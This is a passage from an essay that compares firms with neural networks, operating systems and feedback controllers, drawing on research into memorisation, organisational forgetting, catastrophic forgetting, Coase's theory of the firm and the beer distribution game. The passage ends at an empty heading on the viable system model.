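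Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight alongside the 3.6 bits. That estimate came from teaching models invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris's general approach but had models memorise random labels, and found about 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that engineers can train without changing the original model. Its highest measurement for one model was 2.00 bits per weight, though the true capacity may be higher.

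The adapter experiments also show how much such figures depend on the method. Each random string contained 704 bits of information. One model, trained on ordinary text, predicted random strings so poorly that encoding one would have taken 1,068 bits. Training an adapter on the largest set of strings reduced this to about 840 bits, even for strings the model had never seen, so the adapter had clearly learned something about random text in general. But it did not bring any string below 704 bits, so its measured memorization was zero. Differences in tasks, training time and scoring make it unsafe to treat 3.6 bits, or any other figure, as a constant of neural networks.

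All the estimates suggest that weights are an inefficient way to store isolated facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a calculation that a model would need about a trillion weights, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. An ordinary disk can hold the same facts and return them without error. Weights are better for patterns that apply to many cases, such as grammar.

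Nobody has a comparable figure for a firm. Adding up the size of its files would leave out the skills of its staff and include documents that no one will open again.

### How firms forget

Economists infer what a firm has learned from its costs. In many industries, the labour needed for each unit falls as output accumulates, roughly according to

hours per unit = a × E^(−b),

where E is experience and a and b are constants. The simplest version counts every unit the firm has ever made as experience, so nothing is ever lost. To allow for forgetting, economists let experience shrink each month by a fixed proportion:

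E this month = λ × E last month + this month's output.

If λ is 1, the firm forgets nothing. If λ is 0.9, it loses 10% of its experience every month and has to keep producing to replace what it lost.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, applied this idea to American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated λ at around 0.75, which means a yard lost about a quarter of its experience each month. Lanier Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. When demand fell in the 1970s and Lockheed cut production, each aircraft began to take more labour to build. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience each month.

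These rates have very different consequences. Suppose that doubling experience cuts labour by 20%, and that a plant stops work for a year.

| | Loss of 25% a month | Loss of 4% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Experience left after a year | 3% | 61% |
| Rise in hours per unit | about 200% | about 17% |
| Time to lose half | 2.4 months | 17 months |

Even if a plant never stopped producing, its experience would level off at a steady rate of output, once each month's production added only as much experience as was lost. That limit is four months' worth of output if the plant loses 25% of its experience a month, and 25 months' worth if it loses 4%.

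The shipyard figure is surprisingly high if routines are stored in procedural memory, because a welder doesn't forget how to weld in ten weeks. Argote, Beckman and Epple allowed for hiring and departures and found that they made no significant difference, so the loss of experienced people probably doesn't explain the figure. Knowledge of how to coordinate the work may have decayed faster than individual skill, for instance when managers moved people between teams. That would fit Nelson and Winter's claim that people's knowledge is effective only in its usual setting, but we can't confirm this explanation from the output figures.

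The shipbuilders may have learned less than their rising output suggested. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used newly found records from Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker had risen impressively, but so had equipment per worker, and the ships had become more likely to develop fractures serious enough to threaten their crews. If some of the apparent learning came from better equipment and hastier work, the apparent forgetting may also have had other causes.

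Production data for three American army vehicles, the M-113, the M-60 and the Abrams tank, gave little support to the theory that firms forget. Benkard's evidence is easier to interpret than that from the shipyards, because production fell for a long time after a period of learning, and labour requirements then went back up. Firms probably do forget, but the rate seems to differ so much between settings that neither 4% nor 25% should be taken as typical.

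### How networks forget

A file of weights can sit unused for ten years and still produce the same outputs. But training a network on something new can damage what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) used simple arithmetic to show that training a neural network on new material can make it forget the old. They trained a network on 17 additions involving the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on additions involving the number two. After one round of the new training, it could no longer answer the old problems correctly.

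The two-weight network shows why. Suppose both its weights are 1, and it has been trained only to answer 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Engineers then train it to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Since the second input is 0, w₂ has no effect on this answer and receives no correction. Training raises w₁ to 3, which gets the new answer right, but the network now answers 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1.

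The network could have fit both examples. With w₁ at 3 and w₂ at −1, it would answer 2 and 3 correctly. Training did not find these weights because the old example no longer contributed to the loss. If engineers alternate between the old and new examples, the weights settle at 3 and −1.

The most direct remedy is therefore replay, which mixes old material with new, but it requires keeping the old data and training on it again. Another approach is to estimate which weights matter most for old tasks and penalise changes to them. A third is to train only a small part of the network, such as an adapter. These methods belong to a field called continual learning, which aims to let a network keep learning without losing what it already knows.

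*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) compared ways of teaching new facts to a language model. Updating all the model's weights lowered its score on an older set of questions by 89%, and using an adapter lowered it by 71%. Another method used a model with a large built-in table of memory entries, and updated only the entries that the new facts used much more than other text did. This model learned as much, but its score on the older questions fell by only 11%.

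How much a network forgets also depends on how it is trained. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on correct answers, even when both methods did equally well on the new task. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own outputs, so its behaviour tends to stay close to what it was. Training on someone else's answers can change it much more.

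Research on adapter capacity in 2026 helps show how far the third approach can go. An adapter with 10 million weights could hold about 2.5 megabytes at 2 bits per weight. That is enough for many new facts about a business, but if an engineer keeps adding to the same adapter, new facts will eventually overwrite old ones, as in the full network but on a smaller scale.

The evidence from Lockheed suggests that a firm loses skill when it stops practising, whereas a network can lose skill when it is trained on something else. A firm that starts a new product can leave the old production line and its staff alone, and engineers can get a similar separation in a network by giving each task its own adapter. The drawback in both cases is that what one line or adapter learns does not automatically help the other.

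### Corrections, departures and copies

A clerk can correct a wrong price in a catalogue by changing one line. In a neural network, no single weight contains the price, so engineers have to alter many weights at once to correct it. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, showed that they could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by adjusting a block of weights in one layer. Later research found that models edited this way often gave inconsistent answers about related facts.

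A firm's behaviour takes longer to change than its records. If management rewrites the manual, which it may treat as a set of executable rules, employees can carry on in the old way because the habit is in their procedural memory or because the old arrangement prevented conflict. The advantage of records is that anyone can read them one at a time.

Employees take knowledge with them when they leave, whereas a network's weights stay. But turnover does not always do much harm. The Norwegian shipping company mentioned earlier lost half its employees and soon worked much as before, and departures did not explain the forgetting in the Liberty shipyards. Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman (2008) studied a large American retail chain and found that turnover was associated with worse performance on average, with the harm concentrated in stores whose managers followed standard procedures less closely.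 A firm can therefore protect itself to some extent by putting knowledge into standard procedures, at least if its work is as regular as a shop's.

Networks have a kind of turnover too. When a developer replaces a model with a newly trained one, the new model may keep none of the old weights. A customer who had learned how to phrase requests to the old model may have to learn again. It is as if a firm replaced its whole staff overnight with better-qualified people who had never worked there.

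Networks have their clearest advantage over firms in copying, since firms, as Gwern argued, can't be copied exactly. A firm's routines are hard to copy because the people who perform them can't fully describe them, and because the routines depend on tools, layout and colleagues. In the 1990s Intel therefore copied its chip factories down to details that had no known effect on the product. This policy makes sense given Cohen and colleagues' observation about replacement tools, since nobody could be sure which details were part of the routine.

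Evidence from other businesses shows that they copy only some of what others learn. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that shipyards that started later began with higher productivity, so they had apparently learned something from the earlier ones. Once in production, they no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards learned. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) found that pizza shops learned from other shops with the same owner, but not from shops with different owners. Knowledge seems to spread through regular contact.

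Engineers can copy weights exactly only between networks of the same design. To transfer a skill between models of different designs, they usually have to train the second model on the first one's outputs. This is closer to teaching an apprentice than to copying, and the second model may learn the first one's mistakes along with its skills.

A firm also keeps learning as it works. A receptionist who hears the same complaint three times may start warning guests in advance. If a deployed model's weights are fixed, the same misunderstanding can occur in a million conversations without becoming less likely in the next. Its developers can train a later version on those conversations, but that learning happens at the developer's firm, when the firm chooses to do it.

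### An agent with files

An AI agent that can read and write files can keep notes, which a model on its own cannot. Suppose an agent that handles invoices discovers that one supplier always writes dates in American order. It can write this down, and software can put the note into its context window whenever an invoice from that supplier arrives. The note changes the agent's behaviour without changing its weights. A person can read, correct or delete the note. Other agents can use it too, and so can a new model if the developer replaces the current one.

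On these points an agent with files resembles a firm more closely than a trained network does. Its notes are like the firm's records, and the model is like an employee who consults them. But reading about a skill is different from having it. A new employee who has read even the best description of Target the Two will play more slowly than someone who has played 40 hands, and will have to think about each move. An agent's notes likewise take up space in the context window every time it uses them, and they can improve its performance only as far as the model can apply them.

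Agents can avoid some of this by saving programs instead of descriptions. Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft, wrote a short program for each thing it learned to do and added the working ones to a library. It could later reuse these programs, combine them into more complicated ones and use them in a new game world. A stored program runs without further thought, as procedural memory does, but it can also be inspected. The method suits skills that can be written as code and is less useful for skills that are hard to code, such as judging whether a customer is about to lose patience.

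Files also bring back problems that are familiar in firms. As files accumulate, the agent needs a way to find the right one, because a note it doesn't retrieve has no effect. Notes also go out of date. If the supplier switches to European dates, an agent that relies on its old note will misread the dates on later invoices, just as a practised pair of card players may keep using a sequence that no longer suits the target.

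Researchers could measure this with the card game by having pairs of agents play 40 hands, some with files and some without, and then changing the target to the two of clubs. If agents with files improved more before the change than agents without them, and made more errors just after it, their notes would be working like routines. If they noticed the new instruction and ignored the old notes, the files would be working like a firm's records but not like its routines.

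## Is a firm more like an operating system?

A firm's records include rules about who may spend money, hire staff or sign a contract, and managers can read and rewrite these rules line by line. Nothing in a network's weights obviously corresponds to these rules. They look more like the rules of an operating system, such as Windows or Linux, which manages a computer for the programs that run on it.

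### What an operating system does

A textbook from MIT (2012) describes an operating system's job as sharing a computer among programs and offering them better services than the bare hardware does. The people who write it don't write most of those programs and needn't know what they are for. The work has four main parts:

- **Dividing resources.** A computer often runs more programs than it has processors. The operating system lets one program run briefly, takes the processor back and gives it to the next. It also gives each program its own area of memory.
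- **Enforcing permissions.** A program may be able to read a file but not change it.
- **Isolating failures.** According to the xv6 guide's *Operating system organization*, a program with a bug shouldn't affect programs that don't depend on it.
- **Offering shared services.** Programs can all use the same system of files, for example, so none of them needs its own way to find free space on a disk.

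MIT's *OS design* (2025) explains that the processor has an ordinary mode for programs and a privileged mode for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Software must be running in privileged mode to change the tables that determine which memory each program can reach.

Each of these has a rough counterpart in a firm.

| Operating system | Firm |
|---|---|
| Processor time and memory | Budgets, staff and office space |
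| Permissions | Authority to spend, hire or sign |
| Isolation between programs | Separate departments or divisions |
| Files, networking and other services | Payroll, legal advice and IT support |

### One purchase request

A laboratory technician who needs a £4,000 microscope can't pay for it from the firm's bank account, just as a program that needs to save a new file can't write to the disk directly. Both have to make a request.

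1. The technician fills in a form with the item, the price and a budget code. The program supplies a file name and the number of the service it needs. In xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching, the service that opens files is number 15.
2. The form goes to the purchasing department, because the technician can't send it straight to the person who makes payments. The program runs an instruction that switches the processor to privileged mode and starts the kernel at a fixed point, so it can't jump past the kernel's checks.
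3. A purchasing officer checks that the budget has £4,000 left and that the technician's manager has approved the order. The kernel checks that the file name is valid and that the program may create a file there.
4. The officer orders the microscope, and the kernel creates the file.
5. The technician receives an order number to quote in later enquiries. The program receives a number that it uses in later requests to write to the file. If a check fails, the technician gets a refusal and the program gets an error code.

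The likeness is more than superficial, since the parts are related in the same way at each step, but some of it comes from borrowing. Many firms have one person record an invoice, another confirm that the goods arrived and a third authorise payment, so a dishonest clerk can't pay a fictitious supplier without help. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) based a policy for computers on commercial practice. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the policy's main elements were separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", which are approved procedures for changing data. Where engineers copied a firm's controls, the resemblance is not evidence that the same solution arose independently in firms and computers.

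### The argument by premises

The case for preferring this comparison to the neural network has five premises:

1. People write down a firm's formal structure explicitly.
2. They can change it one rule at a time.
3. The firm's parts run their own programs, in the sense that employees and departments have skills and methods that head office did not write.
4. The firm's main task is to coordinate these parts, not to compute an answer.
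5. A neural network has none of these features.

Good evidence supports the first premise. *Two types of bureaucracy* (1996) cites surveys in which over 74% of employees worked in establishments with written job descriptions and 80% in establishments with manuals of rules and procedures. The second premise is plausible. A firm can raise its limit for unapproved purchases without changing its holiday rules, whereas adjusting a network's weights rarely changes one behaviour without affecting others. Burgess's objection that an employee is already a complex network supports the third.

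The fourth premise draws on an old question in economics. In a market, people move to wherever the pay is better. Within a firm, as Ronald Coase observed in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), a worker changes department "because he is ordered to do so". Coase asked why anyone would organise production by command if prices work so well. He answered that using a market has costs, such as those of finding a seller and agreeing a price. Suppose a designer needs 20 small jobs a day from a workshop. If agreeing a price for each took ten minutes, the two would spend more than three hours a day negotiating. If both work for the same firm, the designer can just send instructions. An operating system likewise reassigns a processor without negotiating with the programs.

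In *What is Coordination Theory?*, Malone (1988) separated coordination from the work being coordinated. In a car company, making and assembling the cars is production, while the communication and decisions needed to organise that work are coordination. When several processors solve a mathematical problem together, the calculations are production, and dividing the problem among the processors is coordination.

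This distinction exposes a weakness in the fourth premise. A car company also makes the cars, so only part of it, roughly its management, corresponds to an operating system. The whole firm corresponds to the whole computer, including the programs.

Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, argues that "Incorporation is encapsulation". Programmers use encapsulation to prevent one part of a program from interfering with the inner workings of another. Langlois sees incorporation as similar because the law keeps a corporation's assets separate from those of its shareholders. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, that person's creditors can't seize the corporation's machinery. On this account, the law acts as the operating system, and the firm is more like one of the programs.

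The fifth premise is too strong. Engineers explicitly choose a network's number of layers, and in networks divided into experts, the router does a kind of coordination. The premise is true mainly of the weights. Even if all five premises were true, they would support the comparison only for questions that depend on these features. For example, they help explain how a firm can change its spending limits overnight, but not how it discovers that customers do not want its product.

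### Sharing work among people and processors

Malone and his colleagues used the likeness between firms and operating systems to study both. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1993) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. If three workers need the same machine, they can take turns in order of arrival, use fixed time slots, bid for it, or let a manager decide. Operating systems must also allocate processors and memory, so a method from one field may be useful in the other.

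One such exchange began with Enterprise, a system that let office computers share work over a network. A computer with a task announced it, and other machines bid to do it. While designing it, Malone and his colleagues realised that the possible designs resembled forms of business. The bidding scheme was a market. If one central "broker" assigned all the printing and another all the arithmetic, the network resembled a firm with a department for each function. If each computer kept its own printer and did its own arithmetic, it resembled a firm in which each product division has its own engineers and sales staff.

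Sharing resources involves a trade-off. Suppose two divisions each have a machine that can run for eight hours a day. On Monday one division has ten hours of work and the other has two. If they don't share, the first ends the day with two hours of work left, and the second's machine sits idle for six. If they share, they can finish all the work on Monday, but somebody has to keep track of both machines, and a mistake by that person can delay both divisions.

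Malone and Stephen Smith found the same pattern in their mathematical models. Centralised schemes needed less communication to coordinate work than decentralised markets did, but were much more vulnerable to the failure of a processor. Separate product divisions were easy to coordinate but left capacity unused.

An earlier version, in Malone's *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (1986), was consistent with major changes in the structure of American businesses over the previous century. This is useful but limited support, because Malone already knew the history the model had to fit. The work also produced forecasts, including Malone and Crowston's suggestion that cheaper communication might lead firms to buy more from other firms and make less themselves. If that happened, it would support the account of coordination costs, but it would not show that firms resemble operating systems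 in other ways.

Computer science has also suggested new ways to organise people. Malone and Crowston describe a proposal by Joel Moses for firms with several layers, in which anyone in one layer could direct the work of anyone in the layer below. Software is often built this way, so that any program in one layer can use the services of the layer below. An employee might receive conflicting orders from a dozen people, so the firm would need a way to settle priorities.

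### Walls between departments

Isolation works less well in firms than in computers. It can contain some failures, as in Malone's example, where a breakdown at a factory that makes only Chevrolets doesn't directly affect General Motors' other divisions. But divisions that serve the same customer share a reputation, as IBM's mainframe and PC businesses did, and a manager can't divide a reputation the way an operating system divides memory.

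*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) presents a theory of systems whose parts are only partly separate. One example is an insulated building with two rooms of equal size, separated by a thick wall, each divided into two equal cubicles by a thin partition. The cubicles in one room start at 10°C and 20°C, and those in the other at 24°C and 30°C. After a few hours, the first room is at about 15°C throughout and the second at about 27°C. After several days, the whole building is at 21°C.

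Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building's temperature. Simon thought departmental boundaries acted much like the walls. A payroll clerk's work on a given morning depends on colleagues in payroll and hardly at all on the factory. Over a year, the clerk's work also depends on the factory, but mainly through totals such as the number of people on the payroll.

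Simon also used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why this structure is so useful. Each watch has 1,000 parts. One watchmaker has to start over after every interruption, while the other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the first watchmaker will take about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch.

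Near-decomposability distinguishes firms from ordinary neural networks to some extent. In a standard network layer, each unit receives signals from every unit in the previous layer, so the design does not divide units into separate groups, although training may leave some connections very weak. Simon also found near-decomposability in molecules, where the forces that hold atoms together are stronger than those between molecules, so sharing this property does not make firms especially similar to operating systems.

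The barriers within firms and operating systems also have different causes. Simon noted that people can hold only one conversation at a time, which limits how many colleagues they can work with closely. Engineers isolate programs because a bug or an attack in one could damage the rest.

### Markets inside computers

Coase's question about firms also applies to computers. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Miller and Drexler proposed that pieces of software should buy processor time and memory from one another. They thought that fixed rules for a large and varied computer system were "doomed to gross inefficiency", because any central scheduler would lack information about how urgent each task was. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering* (1988), describes how to allocate processor time by auction.

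They didn't expect everything in the computer to have a price. If a better allocation would save one millisecond and the bidding took two, the auction would waste time. Small pieces of software would therefore form computational "firms", which would trade with one another but use simpler rules internally. This is Coase's explanation of the firm applied to software, and it passes the test of mechanism because the resources used in bargaining would have the same effect in both systems.

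But Miller and Drexler were describing a system that nobody had yet built. Nakai and Van Der Wijngaart (2003), in *Applicability of Markets to Global Scheduling in Grids*, later concluded that the economic theory behind such proposals did not justify the belief that markets were better at sharing out computing work. Even if markets are no better at this, an operating system need not rely on commands, just as the departments in Fioretti's model could pay one another and still belong to one firm.

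### Learning and choosing products

An operating system does not do some of a firm's most important work. Haldar's *The Automatic Corporation* describes a company as a loop in which people propose products, launch them, see how they perform and adjust. Some operating systems lower the priority of a program that has been using a lot of processor time, but they don't check whether anyone wanted the program's results, and they don't replace it with a more popular one.

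Malone and Crowston also point out that people usually think of a computer system's goals as fixed in advance, whereas choosing goals is part of a firm's work. Employees can find a new goal themselves when several of them notice that their projects could combine into something nobody had planned.

A defender could reply that the operating system corresponds only to a firm's rules and administration, while the "programs" choose its products. This answers the objection but narrows the claim, because the comparison then covers how a firm shares out money and authority but not how it decides what to make.

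### Working to rule

Written rules never cover all the work. Staff who want to pressure an employer without striking sometimes "work to rule", doing exactly what the rules require and nothing more. The IWW's *Working to Rule*, a union's account of the tactic, says that many workplace rules are unworkable and that managers often tacitly accept shortcuts. Taxi drivers in Paris have brought traffic to a halt by obeying every regulation in the highway code.

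The union recommends the tactic, so it has a reason to emphasise the effect. But an article in The New York Review of Books also reports that agreed work rules are usually so different from the real work that following them exactly slows production drastically.

This is a serious problem for the comparison, because a computer always works to rule. Suppose the microscope costs £4,050 and the budget has only £4,000 left. A kernel that applied the limit would return an error. A purchasing officer who knew that the laboratory had an important test on Friday might approve the order and sort out the £50 later. The budget would mean nothing if everyone did this, but some discretion keeps many small problems from going up to senior managers.

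### Does RAM lie to a processor?

Employees can also ignore the rules, misreport what they have done or persuade someone to rewrite the rules in their favour. In an online debate about organisations and artificial intelligence, one commenter asked whether RAM, a computer's working memory, lies to a processor. The commenter argued that computer hardware is generally reliable, while people lie, embezzle and forget, regardless of what the system's designers intended.

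An employee is more like a program than like RAM, however, and a program can be written to deceive. MIT's notes tell students to assume that the programs people run are actively malicious and will try to trick the kernel. A program might, for instance, ask the kernel to store data at an address that belongs to the kernel. Operating systems work because the kernel checks such requests, so firms and computers are alike in having untrustworthy parts.

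An operating system can check and prevent more than a firm can. A kernel can look up whether an address belongs to a program, but a sales director can't look up whether a customer was really about to sign. This is one reason it is hard to pay teams for their results. Miller and Drexler add that rules in a computer can be genuine constraints, while human laws can only penalise people who break them. Most of a firm's rules are like laws in this respect.

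Firms can make some rules harder to break by putting them into software. A purchasing system can block any order above £5,000 that lacks a director's approval. Staff may then split a £6,000 order into two orders for £3,000. The programmers can add a check for split orders, but only if they think of it, and staff who understand the check's purpose may find another way to avoid it.

The people who enforce a firm's rules have their own interests. Malone and Crowston note that managers may draw staff and money away from better uses to increase their own power. An operating system would have the same problem if parts of its kernel competed to control the memory, but MIT's students assume that the kernel's code is trustworthy, though it may contain bugs.

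### Formal and informal organisation

One response to these objections is to treat the firm as two systems. The formal organisation, with its budgets and reporting lines, would be like an operating system. The informal organisation, the habits, favours and personal contacts that get the work done, would be closer to a learned network. Like many routines, it develops through experience, and nobody can describe all of it.

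Simon supports the first step of this reply. He wrote that in real organisations the formal hierarchy "exists only on paper", because people have many relationships besides the official ones. But he thought that most of these unofficial channels connect each person with only a few superiors, subordinates and colleagues. If so, the informal organisation also limits who communicates with whom, and may be more like the formal one than the reply suggests.

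Informal contacts also need not result from anything like training. Two people may help each other because they are friends, or because they made a deal that both could explain. To show that the informal organisation is a learned network, researchers would need evidence that contacts strengthen after leading to good results and weaken after leading to bad ones.

A company with many branches could provide some of this evidence by raising the spending limit in a randomly chosen half of them and recording purchases and requests for advice in all of them for a year. If the formal side works like an operating system, purchases should change quickly and other formal procedures should stay the same. If the informal side works like a learned network, people should gradually change whom they ask for advice, depending on whose advice turned out well, and the effects should spread to work unrelated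 to purchasing. If people instead change whom they ask all at once, by agreement, the informal side is closer to a set of unwritten rules.

Working to rule offers another test, because it removes much of the informal organisation and leaves the formal one in place. Researchers could compare how much different kinds of work slow down during such a protest. If the proposed division is right, payroll and routine purchasing will carry on almost normally, while work that depends on judgement and favours will slow down most. If payroll slows down just as much, even the part of the firm most like an operating system depends on people doing more than the rules require.

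## Is a firm more like a guidance system?

Unlike operating systems, firms check whether anyone wants what they produce by counting sales, returns and unsold stock. They change what they do when the figures are worse than expected. Engineers call this feedback control and use it to steer ships, aircraft and torpedoes.

A feedback controller has a target value, which engineers call the set point. It measures the actual value, subtracts it from the set point to find the error, makes a correction that should reduce the error, and measures again. In the simplest version,

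correction = k × (set point − measurement),

where k, the gain, determines how strongly the controller reacts.

### A warehouse with a slow supplier

Suppose a new warehouse holds 60 tonnes of cement and needs 100 before it opens. Every Monday the manager orders half of what is missing, so k is 0.5. If the supplier delivers at once, the Monday counts are 60, 80, 90, 95 and so on towards 100. The manager doesn't need a forecast, and if rain ruins ten tonnes, orders made by the same rule will replace them.

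The rule can go wrong if delivery takes two weeks. The first order, for 20 tonnes of cement, has not arrived by the second Monday, so a manager who looks only at the warehouse floor sees 60 tonnes again and orders another 20. By the third Monday the first order has arrived, so the manager counts 80 tonnes and orders 10 more. When all three orders have arrived, the warehouse has 110 tonnes.

| Monday | Instant delivery | Two-week delay, ignoring orders in transit | Two-week delay, counting orders in transit |
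|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 95 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 110 | 95 |

A manager who subtracts the cement in transit before working out the gap avoids the overshoot and runs only a week behind the warehouse with instant delivery.

A stronger reaction makes the problem worse. Suppose the manager ignores orders in transit, orders the whole gap each week, and can send back any surplus, also with a two-week delay. The stock then goes 60, 60, 100, 140, 140, 100, 60, 60 and keeps repeating this cycle. If the manager ordered 1.2 times the gap, the swings would keep growing. But a manager who counts the cement in transit can safely order the whole gap, because a single order of 40 tonnes closes it.

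### Purpose as control by error

The idea that machines can have purposes in this sense comes largely from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

They wanted to define purpose by what an object does, without looking inside it. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A clock runs in an orderly way, but not towards any such condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose built into the way it works.

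Rosenblueth and colleagues then asked whether signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is happening. A frog strikes at a fly too quickly to correct the movement on the way. The torpedo keeps correcting its course, and they reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. They also separated behaviour that relies on prediction from behaviour that doesn't. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

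Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that feedback could fail. A machine that chases a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot further in the other direction, until it misses the light altogether. They saw a striking similarity to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient's hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

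On this account, a firm and a torpedo can behave alike even though they are built very differently. The comparison still does better than most on the tests of relations and mechanism. Set point, measurement, error and correction are related in the same way in the warehouse and in the light-chasing machine, and both overshoot because they act on signals that don't yet reflect their earlier corrections.

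Norbert Wiener later applied the idea to society in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1954), which defined feedback as control based on actual rather than expected performance. A lift door should open because the lift is there, not because someone has ordered it there. Similarly, a careful firm pays for cement after counting it, not on the date it was due. Wiener also described a higher kind of feedback, in which past results change a whole policy, not just the next movement. The warehouse, for example, might change its ordering rule after its stock overshoots.

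Wiener warned that corporations, armies and government bureaus are "machines of flesh and blood". He argued that an organisation using people as cogs is a machine whatever its parts are made of, and that it will give the right answers only if people ask it the right questions. He offered no evidence that corporations steer by feedback.

### The beer game

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) provides some evidence from the Beer Distribution Game, a role-playing exercise from MIT. Four players run a brewery's retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. An order takes at least three or four weeks to produce a delivery. Each week, every case in stock costs $0.50 and every case owed to a customer costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost down, but the players may not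 confer.

Customers at first buy four cases a week. In week 5 this rises to eight, where it stays. Only the retailer sees it happen.

Sterman analyzed the 11 of 48 games that had accurate enough records. Their 44 players included students and senior executives. The average team's costs were $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, using only the information that players had, would have kept costs to $204. Orders also swung more widely at each step away from the customer. On average, they peaked at 15 cases a week for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories. Players typically ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and were then left with far too much.

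Sterman found that a version of the feedback rule described their choices well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order).

α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. The equation explained 71% of the variation in a typical player's orders. The average β was only 0.34, so most players made roughly the same mistake as the manager who looked only at the warehouse floor. The best value for both α and β was 1, which means closing the whole gap at once while counting everything on order.

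Two of the factories show how much this matters. The player at one ignored goods on order and tried to close 65% of the gap each week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this player raised production orders from 4 to 50, and the factory's stock peaked at 69 cases. The player at the other factory counted everything on order and closed 35% of the gap each week. That distributor's orders rose to 50, but the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

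Afterwards, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a rise to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases, followed by a collapse, and some refused to believe the real figures. Many thought they would have done well with better forecasts. As Sterman pointed out, even a perfect forecast would not stop a player who ignores goods on order from ordering too much. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, told all their players how demand would vary, but orders still swung more widely further up the chain.

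The beer game is probably the best evidence for the comparison with guidance systems. An equation with a set point and an error term fits the players' individual decisions and predicts how those decisions will go wrong. But the players had one simple task and a few minutes to learn it. Sterman doubted that managers in real firms forget what they have on order, and thought it more likely that competitors are unaware of one another's orders, as when several developers notice the same shortage of offices and all start to build. American production figures from 1947 to 1987 fit the pattern of the game, since output of materials varied more around its trend (10.0%) than output of consumer goods did (6.2%). Factors other than mistaken orders could also explain this difference.

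### Reacting instead of forecasting

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that firms avoid having to predict an uncertain future by reacting to short-run feedback. A firm waits until something goes wrong, such as a missed sales target, fixes it, and waits for the next problem. In the terms of the 1943 essay, such a firm is more like the amoeba, which only follows its target, than the cat, which runs toward where it expects the mouse to be.

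How well feedback works depends on how long a correction takes to have an effect. A café that runs out of milk can buy more within the hour, so forecasting demand precisely would be a waste of effort. An airline that orders aircraft whenever its flights are full may receive them years later, in a recession. Firms with long delays have to predict, and most do so to some extent. Even Sterman's players forecast demand, though the equation assumes they based their forecasts on orders recently received.

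Reacting also has advantages that explain why people keep doing it. Sterman noted that his rule requires no understanding of the whole system and eventually corrects its own mistakes, including overreactions. With well-chosen settings, it would also have kept costs low in his experiment. The players' costs were about ten times higher, largely because they took too little account of goods on order.

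### Requisite variety

A controller also needs enough different corrections. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby measured this by variety, the number of states that an observer can distinguish in a system. Beer, whose management theory builds on Ashby, gives the derivation. If a regulator always responds in the same way, the outcomes will be as varied as the disturbances. With two responses available, it can at best halve their variety. In general,

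number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

Suppose a hotel's guests have 12 kinds of problem, and no single response produces the same result for any two of them. If the staff have only three responses, there will be at least four different results. To give every guest the same result, a solved problem, the staff need 12 responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

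A firm that lacks requisite variety can reduce the variety it faces, for example by offering three standard packages instead of tailoring each stay. It can also increase its own variety, for example by letting receptionists decide how to compensate a guest. Beer's example of a policy with too little variety is an order to "cut all stocks or costs by 10 per cent", which treats every department alike whatever its condition.

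Critics told Beer that the law was a tautology, and he replied that all mathematics is "either tautologous or wrong". This is fair, but we can learn only a limited amount about firms from a tautology. Like the data-processing inequality, the law sets a bound that applies to any system, and it does not specify which of the guests' problems the hotel should distinguish.

### The viable system model

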